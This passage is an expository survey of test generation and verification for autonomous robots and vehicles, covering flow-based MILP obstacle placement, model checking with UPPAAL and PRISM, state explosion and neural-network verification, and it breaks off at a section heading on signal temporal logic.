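Badithela tried to simplify the game by replacing the follower's problem with its dual, an equivalent minimisation problem. The resulting single minimisation multiplied unknowns together, and such problems are NP-hard in general. However, whenever the bypass flow is zero, the dual variables that multiply the cuts have the same values as the cuts. Setting them equal from the start and allowing only whole cuts removes the products and makes "no bypass" an ordinary constraint. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which has linear constraints and both whole-number and continuous variables.

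Graebener and colleagues present this version in a 2024 preprint, which their group's website lists as submitted to *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* that year. The group has also released the method as an open-source Python package, Floras.

### The product graph

The 2024 method needs a finite transition system for the robot, with one initial state and at least one terminal state in which the mission ends. The engineer also specifies the test harness, the set of moves the tester can block.

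The system objective must include at least one place to visit. It can also include safety requirements, such as G ¬(fuel = 0), and reactions, such as G (sample → F drop-off). The test objective consists only of visits, in any order or a fixed order. To test a reaction, the engineer adds its trigger to the test objective. For example, adding F sample forces the robot to collect a sample, and the system objective then requires the robot to drop it off.

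A tool translates each objective into a deterministic Büchi automaton, which tracks the robot's progress towards that objective. For "eventually reach the goal", the automaton needs only two states, "not yet" and "done". The current states of the two automata form the history variable q. The product graph has a node (s, q) for each combination of robot state s and history q that a run can reach, so the same cell appears as different nodes before and after the robot has met the test objective.

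Three sets of nodes matter for the rest of the method:

- The source is the initial state with the initial history.
- The intermediate nodes are those where the robot has met the test objective but not yet the system objective.
- The target nodes are those where it has met the system objective.

A successful run is a path from the source to a target, and a bypass is such a path that contains no intermediate node.

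An example from Badithela's chapter has 15 cells. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and must reach one of two goals. The test objective is to visit at least one of three marked cells first. Floras's documentation gives the layout:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | goal | | marked | | goal |
| Row 1 | | | | | |
| Row 2 | marked | | start | | marked |

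The product graph has 27 nodes. Each of the 12 unmarked cells, including the two goals, has one node for a robot that has visited a marked cell and one for a robot that has not. Each of the three marked cells has only the first kind of node. The tester has to make it impossible for the robot to reach a goal without first visiting a marked cell.

### Removing every bypass

For each edge e of the product graph, the program has a variable d(e), which is 1 if the tester blocks the move and 0 otherwise. It also gives each node v outside the intermediate set a number μ(v) between 0 and 1. Two constraints remove the bypasses:

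- μ(source) − μ(target) ≥ 1
- d(u, v) ≥ μ(u) − μ(v), for every edge (u, v) that does not touch an intermediate node.

The first constraint sets μ to 1 at the source and 0 at every target, so μ falls by 1 in total along any bypass. By the second constraint, the values of d along the bypass must add up to at least 1. Since each d is 0 or 1, every bypass contains at least one blocked move.

These constraints alone would let the tester block every path to the goal. The program therefore also includes a flow f from source to target, with d(e) + f(e) ≤ 1 on every edge, so a blocked edge carries no flow. A positive flow means at least one path through the test objective remains open.

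### Leaving a route open from the robot's viewpoint

A test can be unfair even when a path to the goal survives. In the corridor, the tester could keep both ends closed until the robot has visited both marked cells. This removes every bypass and still leaves a path to the goal in the product graph. But the robot is not told that the marked cells matter, so it would find both exits closed and have no reason to keep moving.

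The method rules this out with feasibility constraints. For each history q and each state in which a run can enter q, the program copies a smaller graph that tracks only the system objective. It applies all the cuts for q to this copy and requires at least one unit of flow from the entry state to the goal. A test that closes both exits fails this check at the start of the run. Tests with only static obstacles do not need the check. They block the same moves throughout the run, so any path in the product graph is also open from the robot's viewpoint.

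The constraints are there to respect four assumptions that the system may make about its test environment:

- **A1.** The environment consists of static obstacles, reactive obstacles and test agents, and the system knows how the agents can move.
- **A2.** The environment never takes an action that makes unsafe behaviour inevitable. For example, it does not block a move to which the system has already committed, and agents do not run into the system.
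- **A3.** The environment never takes an action that inevitably blocks every path to the goal.
- **A4.** If the system and the environment are stuck in a livelock, in which neither makes progress, the system has the option of breaking it by taking a different path.

Badithela's chapter explains why the usual synthesis setting does not suit a system with these assumptions. An environment that can place obstacles freely can always trap the system, so no controller wins against every environment. The assumption that a path to the goal always remains is hard to express in LTL, because it concerns what the system could do and not only what happens in the run.

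The method also assumes that the system can observe which moves are blocked in its current state before choosing a move. The basic version requires that the system can reverse any move, except one into a terminal state, so that it can back out and look for another way. Extra checks can replace this requirement.

The vehicle at the crossing fails the feasibility check. Its only route runs from cell 1 to cell 2, so a pedestrian who blocks that move leaves it with no path. The engineer can avoid this by adding the number of steps the vehicle has waited in cell 1 to its state. The pedestrian may then stand on the crossing for five steps, because each wait brings the vehicle closer to a state from which it can cross. However, the faulty controller passes this test because nothing triggers its interruption counter.

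Using five interruptions as the test objective fails for the same reason as it does with fault models. A correct vehicle may drive on as soon as it sees that the way is clear, which counts as a bypass here.

### Choosing the least restrictive test

Many sets of cuts can satisfy all these constraints. The program chooses among them by maximising

F − (1/|E|) Σ d(e)

where F is the total flow from source to target and |E| is the number of edges, leaving out those on which the robot stays put. The flow is a whole number and the second term is at most 1, so the program first makes the flow as large as possible and then removes unnecessary cuts.

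In the grid example, the optimal solution has a flow of 3 and 14 cuts, which correspond to four static obstacles. Floras places them as walls between these pairs of cells, given as (row, column):

- (1,0) and (1,1)
- (0,1) and (1,1)
- (1,3) and (1,4)
- (0,3) and (0,4)

The robot can still reach the left goal through the marked cell in the bottom left corner or the one at the top, and the right goal through the marked cell in the bottom right corner. Each of these cells carries one of the three units of flow.

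Four walls require 14 cuts because a wall blocks movement in both directions, before and after the robot has met the test objective. The wall beside the right goal accounts for only two cuts, because the run ends at the goal and the robot never comes back out, but each of the other three walls accounts for four.

The product graph has 73 edges available to the program, so the objective is 3 − 14/73, or about 2.81. Moving the wall between (0,1) and (1,1) to the edge of the left goal, between (0,0) and (0,1), would save two cuts, but it would also close the route through the top marked cell and reduce the objective to 2 − 12/73, or about 1.84.

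Flow is a rough measure of the robot's freedom. The start cell in this grid has only three neighbours, so the flow could not exceed 3 even if the grid were much larger. In a large open space, the term that removes unnecessary cuts may preserve more of the robot's choices than the flow term does.

Badithela's chapter proves that any solution satisfying the constraints, optimal or not, leaves no bypass and leaves the robot a path to its goal, provided the robot has not already made a mistake. An engineer can therefore stop the solver early and still have a valid test, though only an optimal solution is guaranteed to be the least restrictive.

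The theorems guarantee that every system that behaves correctly reaches its goal and passes through the test objective on the way. A faulty system may crash, get stuck or run out of fuel before it gets to the test objective, and the theorems do not cover where it fails. The tester leaves unsafe moves open, so it does not help the system avoid them.

### Turning cuts into a moving agent

A test agent can block a move by standing in the cell the robot would enter, but it can only be in one cell at a time and may not get there soon enough. The method therefore adapts the MILP by allowing static obstacles only in front of cells the agent cannot occupy, and by adding a small penalty for each cell that has to be blocked. It then uses reactive synthesis to construct a strategy that carries out the chosen cuts.

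The specification for this step is in Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1), a fragment of LTL. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, give its standard form:

(φ_init ∧ G φ_inv ∧ ⋀ᵢ G F φᵢ) → (ψ_init ∧ G ψ_inv ∧ ⋀ⱼ G F ψⱼ)

The left side contains assumptions about how the environment starts, what is always true of it and what happens infinitely often. The right side contains the same three kinds of requirement for the component that the tool constructs. Synthesis from this restricted form is much faster than from full LTL, taking time proportional to N³, where N is the number of states needed to describe the problem.

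Here the tool constructs the test agent, so the assumptions describe the robot. They say where it starts, which moves it can make, how those moves change the history, that it keeps pursuing its objective and that it does not run into the agent. The agent in turn has to meet these guarantees:

- It moves only as its own dynamics allow, taking turns with the robot.
- It never moves into the robot's cell.
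- If the solution cuts the move from s to s′ at history q, the agent stands in s′ whenever the robot is about to move from s at that history.
- It does not block any other move from the robot's current cell.
- If it enters a cell from which it blocks the robot's every route to the goal, it leaves at its next step.

If the specification is unrealisable, the method adds a constraint requiring at least one cut outside the failed set C and solves the MILP again. It repeats this until it finds a strategy or runs out of solutions.

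Badithela's first maze shows why this loop is necessary. The robot has to visit three marked cells, and the agent can only stay still or walk up the middle column, leaving the grid at the top. One set of cuts required the agent to stand next to the robot in that column. If the agent stayed there, it would block every path to the goal, and the robot would have no reason to turn back towards the marked cell it had missed. If the agent moved away, the robot could go on to the goal without visiting that cell. The method excluded four sets of cuts before finding one the agent could carry out.

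Badithela proves that any strategy the method returns is correct. A failed search doesn't prove that no workable test exists, because the rule about where static obstacles may go could exclude one.

Using a GR(1) tool for the whole problem, without the MILP, would require a specification that records which moves the tester has blocked, and n moves have 2ⁿ combinations. GR(1) synthesis also cannot maximise flow. When Badithela tried it with static obstacles, the tool returned an arrangement that satisfied the formula trivially by leaving the robot no way to reach its goal.

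### How hard the problem is

Choosing the cuts is NP-hard in the size of the product graph, whether the obstacles are static or reactive. For static obstacles, Badithela's proof reduces 3-SAT to this problem. 3-SAT asks for true or false values for variables that satisfy a set of clauses with three terms each. The proof turns each clause into a small graph and joins these graphs end to end. In each clause's graph, every variable has a node with one edge from the start and one to the end. These two edges form a bypass, so the tester has to cut one of them. Cutting the outgoing edge represents "true" and cutting the incoming edge represents "false". The rule for static obstacles forces the same choice for a variable in every clause's graph. A path through an intermediate node then remains in a clause's graph exactly when the chosen values satisfy that clause.

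The product graph can be very large because it grows with the automata, but specifications for robot missions are usually far from the worst case. The next table gives the measured times for the examples in Badithela's chapter.

| Experiment | Test environment | Nodes in product graph | Solving the MILP | Synthesising the agent | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid example | static obstacles | 27 | 0.0003 s | – | 3 |
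| Refuelling | static obstacles | 332 | 0.87 s | – | 2 |
| Mars exploration | static obstacles | 4,073 | 46.6 s | – | 2 |
| Beaver rescue | reactive obstacles | 15 | 0.0001 s | – | 2 |
| Motion primitives | reactive obstacles | 72 | 0.0005 s | – | 3 |
| Maze 1 | test agent | 196 | 0.001 s | 100 s | 1 |
| Patrolling | test agent | 210 | 6.1 s | 16.1 s | 1 |
| Maze 2 | test agent | 80 | 0.03 s | 7.2 s | 2 |

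The MILP was about a thousand times faster on the beaver rescue and motion primitive examples than the group's earlier approach, which solved them as games. Badithela attributes much of the speedup to the solver, since far less work has gone into making algorithms for Stackelberg games efficient.

Random grids show better how the method scales. The next table covers tests with reactive obstacles in which the system must reach a goal and react to certain events. Each entry gives the average time over 20 grids and the share for which the solver found a valid test.

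| Propositions in the objectives | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | 15 × 15 grid | 20 × 20 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 s, 100% | 61 s, 100% | 72 s, 100% | 85 s, 100% |
| 5 | 17 s, 100% | 78 s, 100% | 160 s, 100% | 280 s, 90% |
| 7 | 53 s, 100% | 331 s, 90% | 585 s, 15% | 600 s, 0% |

The solver had ten minutes to find a valid test and, once it had one, another minute to find the best test and prove it optimal. Where the average time is just over 60 seconds, the solver probably found a valid test quickly in most grids, then used the full extra minute without completing the proof. The success rates are somewhat inflated because the experiment replaced any grid that the solver showed to have no valid test.

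Longer objectives hinder synthesis more than larger grids do. With three propositions, a 20 × 20 grid takes little longer than a 10 × 10 one. With seven propositions, the solver found no solution for any of the largest grids, and building each product graph had already taken more than 14 minutes. Badithela's code for building the graphs is plain Python, so a better implementation would shorten that step but would not help the solver.

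### Experiments with quadrupeds

The group tried the tests on the Unitree A1, a dog-sized four-legged robot. A lower layer of software handled walking, jumping, standing and lying down, and the high-level controller chose among these behaviours. The tests check only these choices, on the assumption that the lower layer carries out each move as the model describes.

Badithela and colleagues ran the first two experiments with tests computed from the game. In the beaver rescue, the robot had to fetch a beaver from a hallway and bring it back to the laboratory, and the test objective was for the robot to use both doors between them. The robot went out through one door, which closed once the robot had reached the beaver. The robot then came back through the other door, a test that no set of static obstacles can produce.

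In the other experiment, the robot had to get through one of three doors, and the test objective was to make it jump, lie down and stand. Lights at different heights showed which behaviour might unlock a door. The robot stood at the middle door, and the light turned red. It then jumped and stood at another door, again without success. When it lay down at the last door, it had shown all three behaviours, and the light turned green.

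The later experiments used the MILP. In the refuelling test, the robot started with at most ten units of fuel and used one for each move. The test objective was to bring it into the lower part of the grid with fewer than two units left. The solver found 199 cuts, which correspond to eight blocked passages. An engineer would struggle to find this arrangement by hand, because whether a passage should be open depends on how much fuel the robot has used getting there. An empty tank also meets the test objective, but the obstacles always let the robot arrive with one unit and refuel.

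The Mars exploration test combined low fuel with collecting rock and ice samples, which the robot had to drop off before finishing. The hardware run used a valid but suboptimal set of obstacles, with a flow of 1 where 2 was possible. The robot collected both samples, refuelled twice, dropped the samples off and reached its goal.

In two more experiments, a second quadruped acted as the test agent. In the patrolling test, it walked up and down the middle column of the grid and kept the first robot from crossing until that robot had too little fuel to reach its goal directly. The first robot then refuelled and finished without further interference.

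The second maze gives the clearest evidence that the agent adapts to the system. The robot had to visit two marked cells before the goal. It visited the upper one first, and the agent blocked it there and again when it tried the centre. The robot then turned to the lower path, visited the other marked cell and reached the goal. In a simulation with a controller that took the lower path first, the same strategy blocked the robot until it had visited the upper cell.

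All these tests achieved their objectives, as the theorems predict for a correct system. The experiments do not measure how good the tests are at finding bugs. They include no count of faults found, and nothing comparable to the 73 altered programs in the Eu:CROPIS study. In at least the first two quadruped experiments, TuLiP, a toolbox that synthesises controllers from temporal logic specifications, produced the high-level controller, so a failure would have been surprising. Comparing these tests with random obstacles or hand-designed tests on deliberately faulty controllers would show how much a hard situation helps to reveal mistakes.

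Badithela also lists coverage as an open problem. The method generates a test for an objective that an engineer has already chosen, but it does not help the engineer choose objectives or decide when enough of them have been tested. The flow-based tests also leave out exact timing. Graebener and colleagues suggest leaving details such as timing, friction and the exact positions of agents to a falsification tool.

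When a robot fails, the engineer still has to find out which component was responsible. Graebener's thesis addresses this with assume-guarantee contracts, which state what each component must do if its inputs meet certain conditions. The tool Pacti uses these contracts to trace a broken system-level guarantee to its possible causes, which can leave the engineer with fewer statements to check. Pacti did not originally support temporal formulas, but in 2026 Narter and colleagues extended it to contracts written in GR(1) and demonstrated it on an automated emergency-braking system.

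## Model checking the system with all its possible environments

The flow-based method only needs a model of the moves available to a robot, while model checking also needs the rule the robot uses to choose among them. But model checking covers every run that the controller and its environment could produce together, so the engineer doesn't have to suspect a particular fault or choose a hard situation in advance.

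Computer scientists developed model checking in the early 1980s to prove designs correct. When the proof fails, the checker returns a counterexample, a run of the model that violates the specification. Engineers normally study it to find the cause. Counterexamples can also serve as test cases, a use that researchers first proposed about a decade before Fraser, Wotawa and Ammann (2009) surveyed it in *Testing with model checkers*. Okun and Black (2003), in *Issues in Software Testing with Model Checkers*, hoped that automatic test generation would draw practitioners to formal methods, which most developers considered too hard and tedious.

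### Searching every reachable state

The engineer describes the controller and the environment as two transition systems. The environment's description lists every move that the rules allow in each state, rather than prescribing a strategy, and the checker explores all of them. Combining the two descriptions gives one system in which each state records the state of both the controller and the environment.

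The checker starts from the initial state, generates every possible successor, discards those it has already visited, and continues until it finds a violation or no new states remain. If it finds no violation, then no run of the model, however long, violates the safety property. A monitor can never establish this, but the checker can because it only has to examine the continuations that the model permits.

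For the faulty controller at the crossing, a state records the vehicle's cell, the pedestrian's position, whether the last look was clear, and the number of interruptions from 0 to 5. That gives at most 5 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 120 states. If the pedestrian starts on the kerb and the controller clears its memory on leaving cell 1, only 19 can occur. A breadth-first search finds 12 of these by step 5, then one more per step as the interruptions accumulate, and reaches the collision at step 12. Because it checks shorter runs before longer ones, it returns the twelve-step run in the table from the first section. The pedestrian's column in that table can be used directly as a test script.

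Model checking can find the collision without anyone suspecting the counter, but only if the model includes the counter. If an engineer builds the model from a design document that mentions only the two-look rule, the model has at most 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states, and the checker reports that no collision is possible, even though the real vehicle can collide.

### Checking LTL with automata

Searching for a bad state is enough for a simple safety property, but the mission G F (pedestrian on kerb) → F (vehicle at 4) can fail only in an infinite run. The standard method handles any LTL formula in four steps:

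1. Negate the formula. Here the negation is G F (pedestrian on kerb) ∧ G ¬(vehicle at 4), which describes a vehicle that never arrives although the pedestrian keeps returning to the kerb.
2. Translate the negation into a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite sequence if it can read the sequence while passing through an accepting state infinitely often.
3. Combine the automaton with the model, so that it reads the labels of each run.
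4. Search the combined system for a reachable loop that contains an accepting state.

The combined system has finitely many states, so if a violating run exists, at least one consists of a finite beginning followed by a loop repeated for ever. The search takes time proportional to the size of the model but, in the worst case, exponential in the length of the formula. This is still less computation than synthesis from LTL requires, partly because the automaton need not be deterministic.

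Without the counter, the checker finds a loop in which the alternating pedestrian blocks the vehicle for ever. With the counter, no such loop exists, because a pedestrian who keeps returning to the kerb either gives the vehicle two clear looks in a row or causes a fifth interruption, and the vehicle drives on in both cases. The faulty controller therefore fulfils its mission.

The incomplete model thus misses a real collision and predicts a blockage that the real vehicle would escape. The second mistake can help to correct the first. If the tester replays the alternating pedestrian, the real vehicle enters cell 2 at step 12 without two clear looks, which is impossible in the model, so the engineer knows that the model lacks something.

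### Obtaining tests on purpose

A model that satisfies its specification yields no counterexamples, so a tester who wants test cases from it has to make a claim that is probably false. Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Coverage Based Test-Case Generation using Model Checkers*, give the example of asserting that a program can never take the "true" branch at a certain decision. If it can, the checker refutes the claim with a sequence of inputs that leads there. To cover a transition from state A to state B with condition C, the tester asserts

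G ¬(A ∧ C ∧ X B)

and repeats this for every transition in the model.

They were mainly interested in modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding criterion from civil aviation. For each condition in a decision, the tests must include two cases that differ only in that condition and produce different outcomes. A decision with N conditions may need as few as N + 1 tests, because pairs can share a case. Finding those tests by hand is laborious, but a model checker can derive them from the model.

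At the crossing, the tester can assert G ¬(interruptions = 5). The checker returns an eleven-step run that ends just before the vehicle advances blindly, and the tester doesn't need a rule against collisions to find it. If the checker had proved the assertion instead, the fifth interruption could never occur and the code that handles it would be dead.

A counterexample brings about the situation in one run of the controller in the model. This guarantee is narrower than that of Graebener and colleagues' obstacles, which work for any correct controller.

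### Flight software

*Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) provides some of the best industrial evidence for exhaustive checking. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, and the University of Minnesota built tools that translate the diagrams engineers use to design flight software into the input languages of several model checkers. The tools also turn each counterexample into a script that the engineer can step through in a simulator.

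One study checked the software that decides which information appears on a pilot's display panels, including after a component fails. Each of its five parts had between 9.8 × 10⁹ and 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states. The largest had too many to visit one at a time, so the team used NuSMV, a symbolic model checker, which stores large sets of states as compact logical expressions and computes the successors of a whole set at once. They checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions of the design.

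Two teams checked the software that manages redundant components in a Lockheed Martin unmanned aircraft. Both worked from the same requirements, one using a model checker and the other using tests. The model-checking team wrote 62 properties and found 12 errors. The testing team spent almost half as much time and found none.

The comparison overstates the advantage of model checking because, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the testing was not comprehensive. None of the 12 errors fell into the two classes that can affect the safety of flight, and three came from requirements that the software did not yet implement. The kind of error that the checker found is more informative than the comparison. The errors tended to involve intermittent failures, nearly simultaneous failures or particular combinations of them. Like the five interruptions, these are sequences that a tester is unlikely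 to try by chance.

### Adding time

A model with discrete steps can express "within ten seconds" only by counting steps. A timed automaton has clocks, which are real-valued variables that all increase at the same rate. A transition can require that a clock has reached a certain value, and can reset it. Since time is continuous, such a model has infinitely many states. The model checker UPPAAL makes the search finite by grouping clock values into zones, such as "the vehicle has waited between two and five seconds", and exploring whole zones at a time.

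Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, used UPPAAL to test a robot that helps a person assemble a table by handing over its legs. The robot should release a leg only if its sensors show that the person is looking at it, holding it and has a hand close to it. The researchers took about 10.5 hours to model the person, the sensors and the robot's code as timed automata, with 53 states and 72 transitions in total. They then wrote 91 properties describing situations of interest, and UPPAAL took between 0.001 and 33.36 seconds to return a run for each.

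The researchers removed the robot's own steps from these runs, kept what the person and the sensors did, and filled in concrete values to make 160 tests for the real control code in a 3D simulator. They compared these tests with 160 random ones and 160 from a model built of belief-desire-intention agents, programs that choose plans based on their beliefs and goals. The table shows how many tests in each set violated a requirement.

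| Requirement | Random | Model checking | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide in time whether to release the leg | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Release the leg if the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Keep the leg if the person is not ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Keep the hand open when the person is too close | 31 | 2 | 4 |

A tester needs to see a fault only once, so whether a method found any violation of a requirement matters more than how many it found. Random tests revealed violations of two of the four requirements, model checking revealed violations of three, and the agents revealed violations of all four. Araiza-Illan and colleagues prefer the agents, which also took only about six hours to model. However, the agents' lead in finding violations depends on two runs out of 160, and in a second scenario, a home-care robot sharing a flat with a small dog, all three methods found violations of all four requirements.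 The case for using either kind of model instead of random testing is stronger, because no random test reached a point where the person asked for four legs and was ready to take at least one of them, while both models produced 24 such tests.

Language models may reduce the hours spent on modelling. *UPPAAi* (2026) documents sessions in which the language model Claude operated UPPAAL. In one session, which took 17 minutes and four main prompts, Claude built and checked six variants of a model of a box-sorting system. The user still had to choose the model's scale and stop a verification that had timed out but continued to block every other request.

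### Adding probability

An engineer may need to know how often a drone with an unreliable actuator will fail its mission, not just whether it can fail. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM take a model whose transitions have probabilities and compute the probability that a run satisfies a property. If the model also leaves some choices open, PRISM computes the highest and lowest probabilities over all ways of making those choices.

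Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM*, modelled a drone that searches an area for objects, carries them to a deposit site and returns to recharge when its battery runs low. They took the duration of each action from small simulations. With three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, the model had 116,191,709 states. PRISM built it in 488 seconds and took 298 to 813 seconds to check each property. The probability of a successful mission was between 0.6787 and 0.7610. The most common failure, finishing the search with objects still missing, had a probability between 0.1808 and 0.2617.

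Hoffmann and colleagues call this far more efficient than simulating the scenario 10,000 times, which takes over two weeks. But PRISM needs whole numbers for times, so the researchers rounded each duration both up and down and left the choice open. The result is therefore a range of eight percentage points. The simulations would estimate the success rate to within about one point and would include the drone's continuous motion. With PRISM, though, an engineer can change the decision rule and have a new answer within half an hour.

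The answer also depends on the probabilities in the model. A follow-up paper, *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016), sets the chance of actuator failure at 0.00018 per second. If that number is wrong, every result that depends on it is wrong too, and exhaustive search won't correct the error.

### State explosion

Each new component multiplies the number of possible states. A new yes-or-no variable can double it, and a numerical variable can increase it even more. Miller and colleagues' teaching example, the control logic of a microwave oven, has 9.8 million reachable states, largely because two of its variables run from 0 to 639. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion.

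For road traffic, even lengthening the runs can make exhaustive search impractical. In *CommonUppRoad*, Gu, Tan and colleagues (2024) converted ten traffic scenes into UPPAAL models and searched them exhaustively for driving strategies that keep the vehicle from colliding or leaving the road. With runs limited to ten time units, each search took between 0.05 and 29 seconds. When they lengthened the runs for one scene, the search time grew exponentially with run length.

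*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) shows how abruptly model checking can become infeasible. The researchers studied a convoy in which vehicles follow a leader automatically, and they checked the actual program that makes a vehicle's decisions rather than a simplified model of it. Checking this program for one vehicle took around 12 hours. When they added two procedures for dealing with communication delays, the checker could no longer verify any property.

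They split the proof in two to handle the size of the convoy. One checker examined the decision program of a single vehicle, using a model of its surroundings that ignored timing and so allowed more behaviour than the real ones. UPPAAL then checked the timing of a leader and three simplified vehicles in less than three seconds. The first part is sound because its model is an over-approximation, which includes every run of the real system and possibly others, so whatever holds for all runs of the model also holds for the real system.

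A simplified model that allows extra behaviour can produce false alarms. At the crossing, an engineer could replace the controller with one that may either wait or advance in cell 1, regardless of its observations. The model shrinks to ten joint states and still contains every run of the faulty controller. But the checker immediately returns a collision at step 2, when the real vehicle would have waited. In counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a program identifies such a run as spurious, adds just enough detail from the real controller to exclude it, and checks again. Enough repetitions would add the counter to the model, provided that the program has access to the controller's code. Simply leaving the counter out, by contrast, is unsafe because it removes a run that the real vehicle can produce.

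Rounding can have the same effect. In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Gu (2024) deliberately gave a car model long intervals between sensor readings and numbers with only one decimal place. UPPAAL synthesised a strategy that was provably collision-free in this model, but in simulations with continuous motion, the car following it came closer to an obstacle than the safe distance. With more precise numbers and more frequent readings, the problem did not occur in any of the 100 simulations. Gu recommends running such a comparison first, since a proof about too coarse a model is of little use.

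Miller and colleagues ran into the numerical limit on the same aircraft project. A component that computes commands for six control surfaces used floating-point numbers throughout, which their checker could not handle. They converted the numbers to integers and lost precision, so a proof about the converted version did not guarantee anything about the original. They could still confirm any error the checker found by reproducing it in the original. The requirements described the component together with the aircraft, but a model of both was too large to check, so the team checked only whether the commands stayed within their limits.

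An engineer who does not need a proof can use statistical model checking, which takes less computation than an exhaustive check. It runs random simulations of the model and estimates how likely a property is to hold. In *Formal Analysis of the Contract Automata Runtime Environment with Uppaal* (2025), exhaustive checks of a communication program produced hundreds of millions of states even for small configurations, while statistical checks of larger ones took a few seconds.

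### Proving the plan and testing its execution

Gu and Enoiu, in *Model-Based Policy Synthesis and Test-Case Generation for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work between proof and testing. In their example, an autonomous quarry from Volvo Construction Equipment, a truck has to collect stones from a wheel loader, take them to one of two primary crushers and then go on to a secondary crusher. UPPAAL Stratego, a version of UPPAAL that also synthesises strategies, treats this as a game in which the truck chooses when to start each action and the environment determines how long it takes. The resulting policy completes the mission whatever the environment does.

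The policy sets the order of the stops but not how the truck steers and brakes between them. A separate tracking controller steers and brakes the truck to follow a reference trajectory, and its behaviour is too nonlinear to verify. Gu and Enoiu therefore test it with reference trajectories as test cases. Reinforcement learning finds speeds and turning angles that bring the truck to each stop on time and at a suitable speed. A model checker then proves that the trajectories keep to the policy's timing and always complete the mission, so that a failure can't be due to an impossible test case.

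The system under test was a Java program containing the tracking controller and a model of the truck's motion. A fault occurred when the truck strayed too far from its trajectory and failed to return in time.

| Time between points on the trajectory | Time to generate ten tests | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 s | 1 |
| 5 | 4.2 s | 2 |
| 1 | 26.4 s | 11 |

Finer trajectories revealed more faults, but they also have more points where a fault can be counted, so the eleven faults may not be eleven separate defects. Gu and Enoiu observed that the controller tended to lose the trajectory when the turning angle changed sharply. They did not compare their trajectories with random or hand-drawn ones.

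### When the system leaves the script

A counterexample fixes the moves of both the system and the environment, so replaying one has the same weakness as any fixed script. If a version of the software pauses in cell 0, it departs from the twelve-step run immediately. The result is then inconclusive, because the specification permits the pause but the environment's remaining moves were chosen for a vehicle in a different position.

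Bloem and colleagues point out that many methods for generating tests with a model checker avoid this problem by assuming a deterministic model, which has exactly one response to each input. Araiza-Illan and colleagues' tests contain only the environment's moves, so they can continue after a departure, but the intended situation may then never arise. To notice this, the tester has to record which situations occurred.

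Another remedy is to run the checker again from the state the system has actually reached. This is practical for the crossing, which has only 19 states, but less so when a single search takes half a minute and the robot is waiting for the person's next move. The adaptive testers that Bloem and colleagues synthesise avoid this delay because the synthesis computes their replies in advance.

### Learned controllers in the loop

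An engineer can copy an interruption counter from a program into a model. A neural network that has learned to drive contains no such rule to copy, so a verifier has to work with the network's arithmetic. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the network and the machine it controls by a single equation:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (F(xₜ) + B u(xₜ) + εₜ) δ

Here xₜ is the state at step t, such as positions and speeds, and δ is the length of a step. F describes how the machine moves by itself, u is the network's output, and B describes how that output acts on the machine. The environment acts through the disturbance εₜ, which can take any value in a given set at each step. A pedestrian can be modelled by including the pedestrian's position in x and choice of speed in ε. The verifier has to show that every run reaches a goal within T steps and never enters an unsafe region.

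Since x is continuous, the verifier can't list the states. Instead, it calculates a region that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then does the same for each later step. If none of these regions overlaps an unsafe region, the system is safe up to step T. If one does, there may be a real violation, or the calculated region may include states the system can't reach.

According to Akinwande and colleagues, some existing tools push regions forward step by step and lose too much precision, while others encode the network and the machine together as a mixed-integer linear program, which does not scale to large networks. Graebener and colleagues solve the same kind of program to place obstacles. Akinwande and colleagues' method puts simple linear bounds on both the network and the machine's motion, and links them across all T steps. Where the bounds are too loose, it divides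 the problem by splitting the range of a state variable or fixing whether a neuron is active, then calculates tighter bounds for each part in parallel on graphics processors. It stops when it has proved every part safe or found a counterexample.

Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools but call scalability the central obstacle, because the best solvers still can't handle the networks and nonlinear motion found in real autonomous systems. The fixed horizon is another limitation. The faulty controller at the crossing first causes a collision at step 12, so a proof that covers only eleven steps would certify it as safe.

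Verifying a neural network by itself is easier than verifying it in a loop, but *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes even the easier task as an open problem. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that engineers can express only a limited range of properties for neural networks. They can easily require a steering command to stay within bounds, but no one has a formula for the set of all camera images that show a pedestrian. A proof about the crossing would therefore usually start from the pedestrian's true position and assume that the vehicle has seen the pedestrian.

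## Searching simulations for violations

In falsification, the tester runs the real software in a simulator, chooses how its surroundings behave, and searches for a run that violates the specification. The tester needs no model of how the software makes its decisions, so falsification can be used to test a neural network that drives a car, even if the network is too large for a verifier to analyse.

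Running the actual program in a simulator avoids one of the main risks of model checking, that the model leaves out something like the interruption counter. The counter is part of the program, so the simulation includes it even if everyone has forgotten it.

Falsification also works when the developer keeps the program's workings secret. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tests prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied only as compiled programs with hidden internal memory. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same difficulty with ships, whose propulsion, navigation and steering may come from different suppliers. Its simulator connects compiled models of these parts through their inputs and outputs, so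 no supplier has to reveal a design.

According to Corso and colleagues, black-box validation is often the only feasible option for large, complex systems. It cannot prove that a system is free of violations, because a search that finds none may have missed one. However, anyone with the simulator can rerun a violation that the search does find.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

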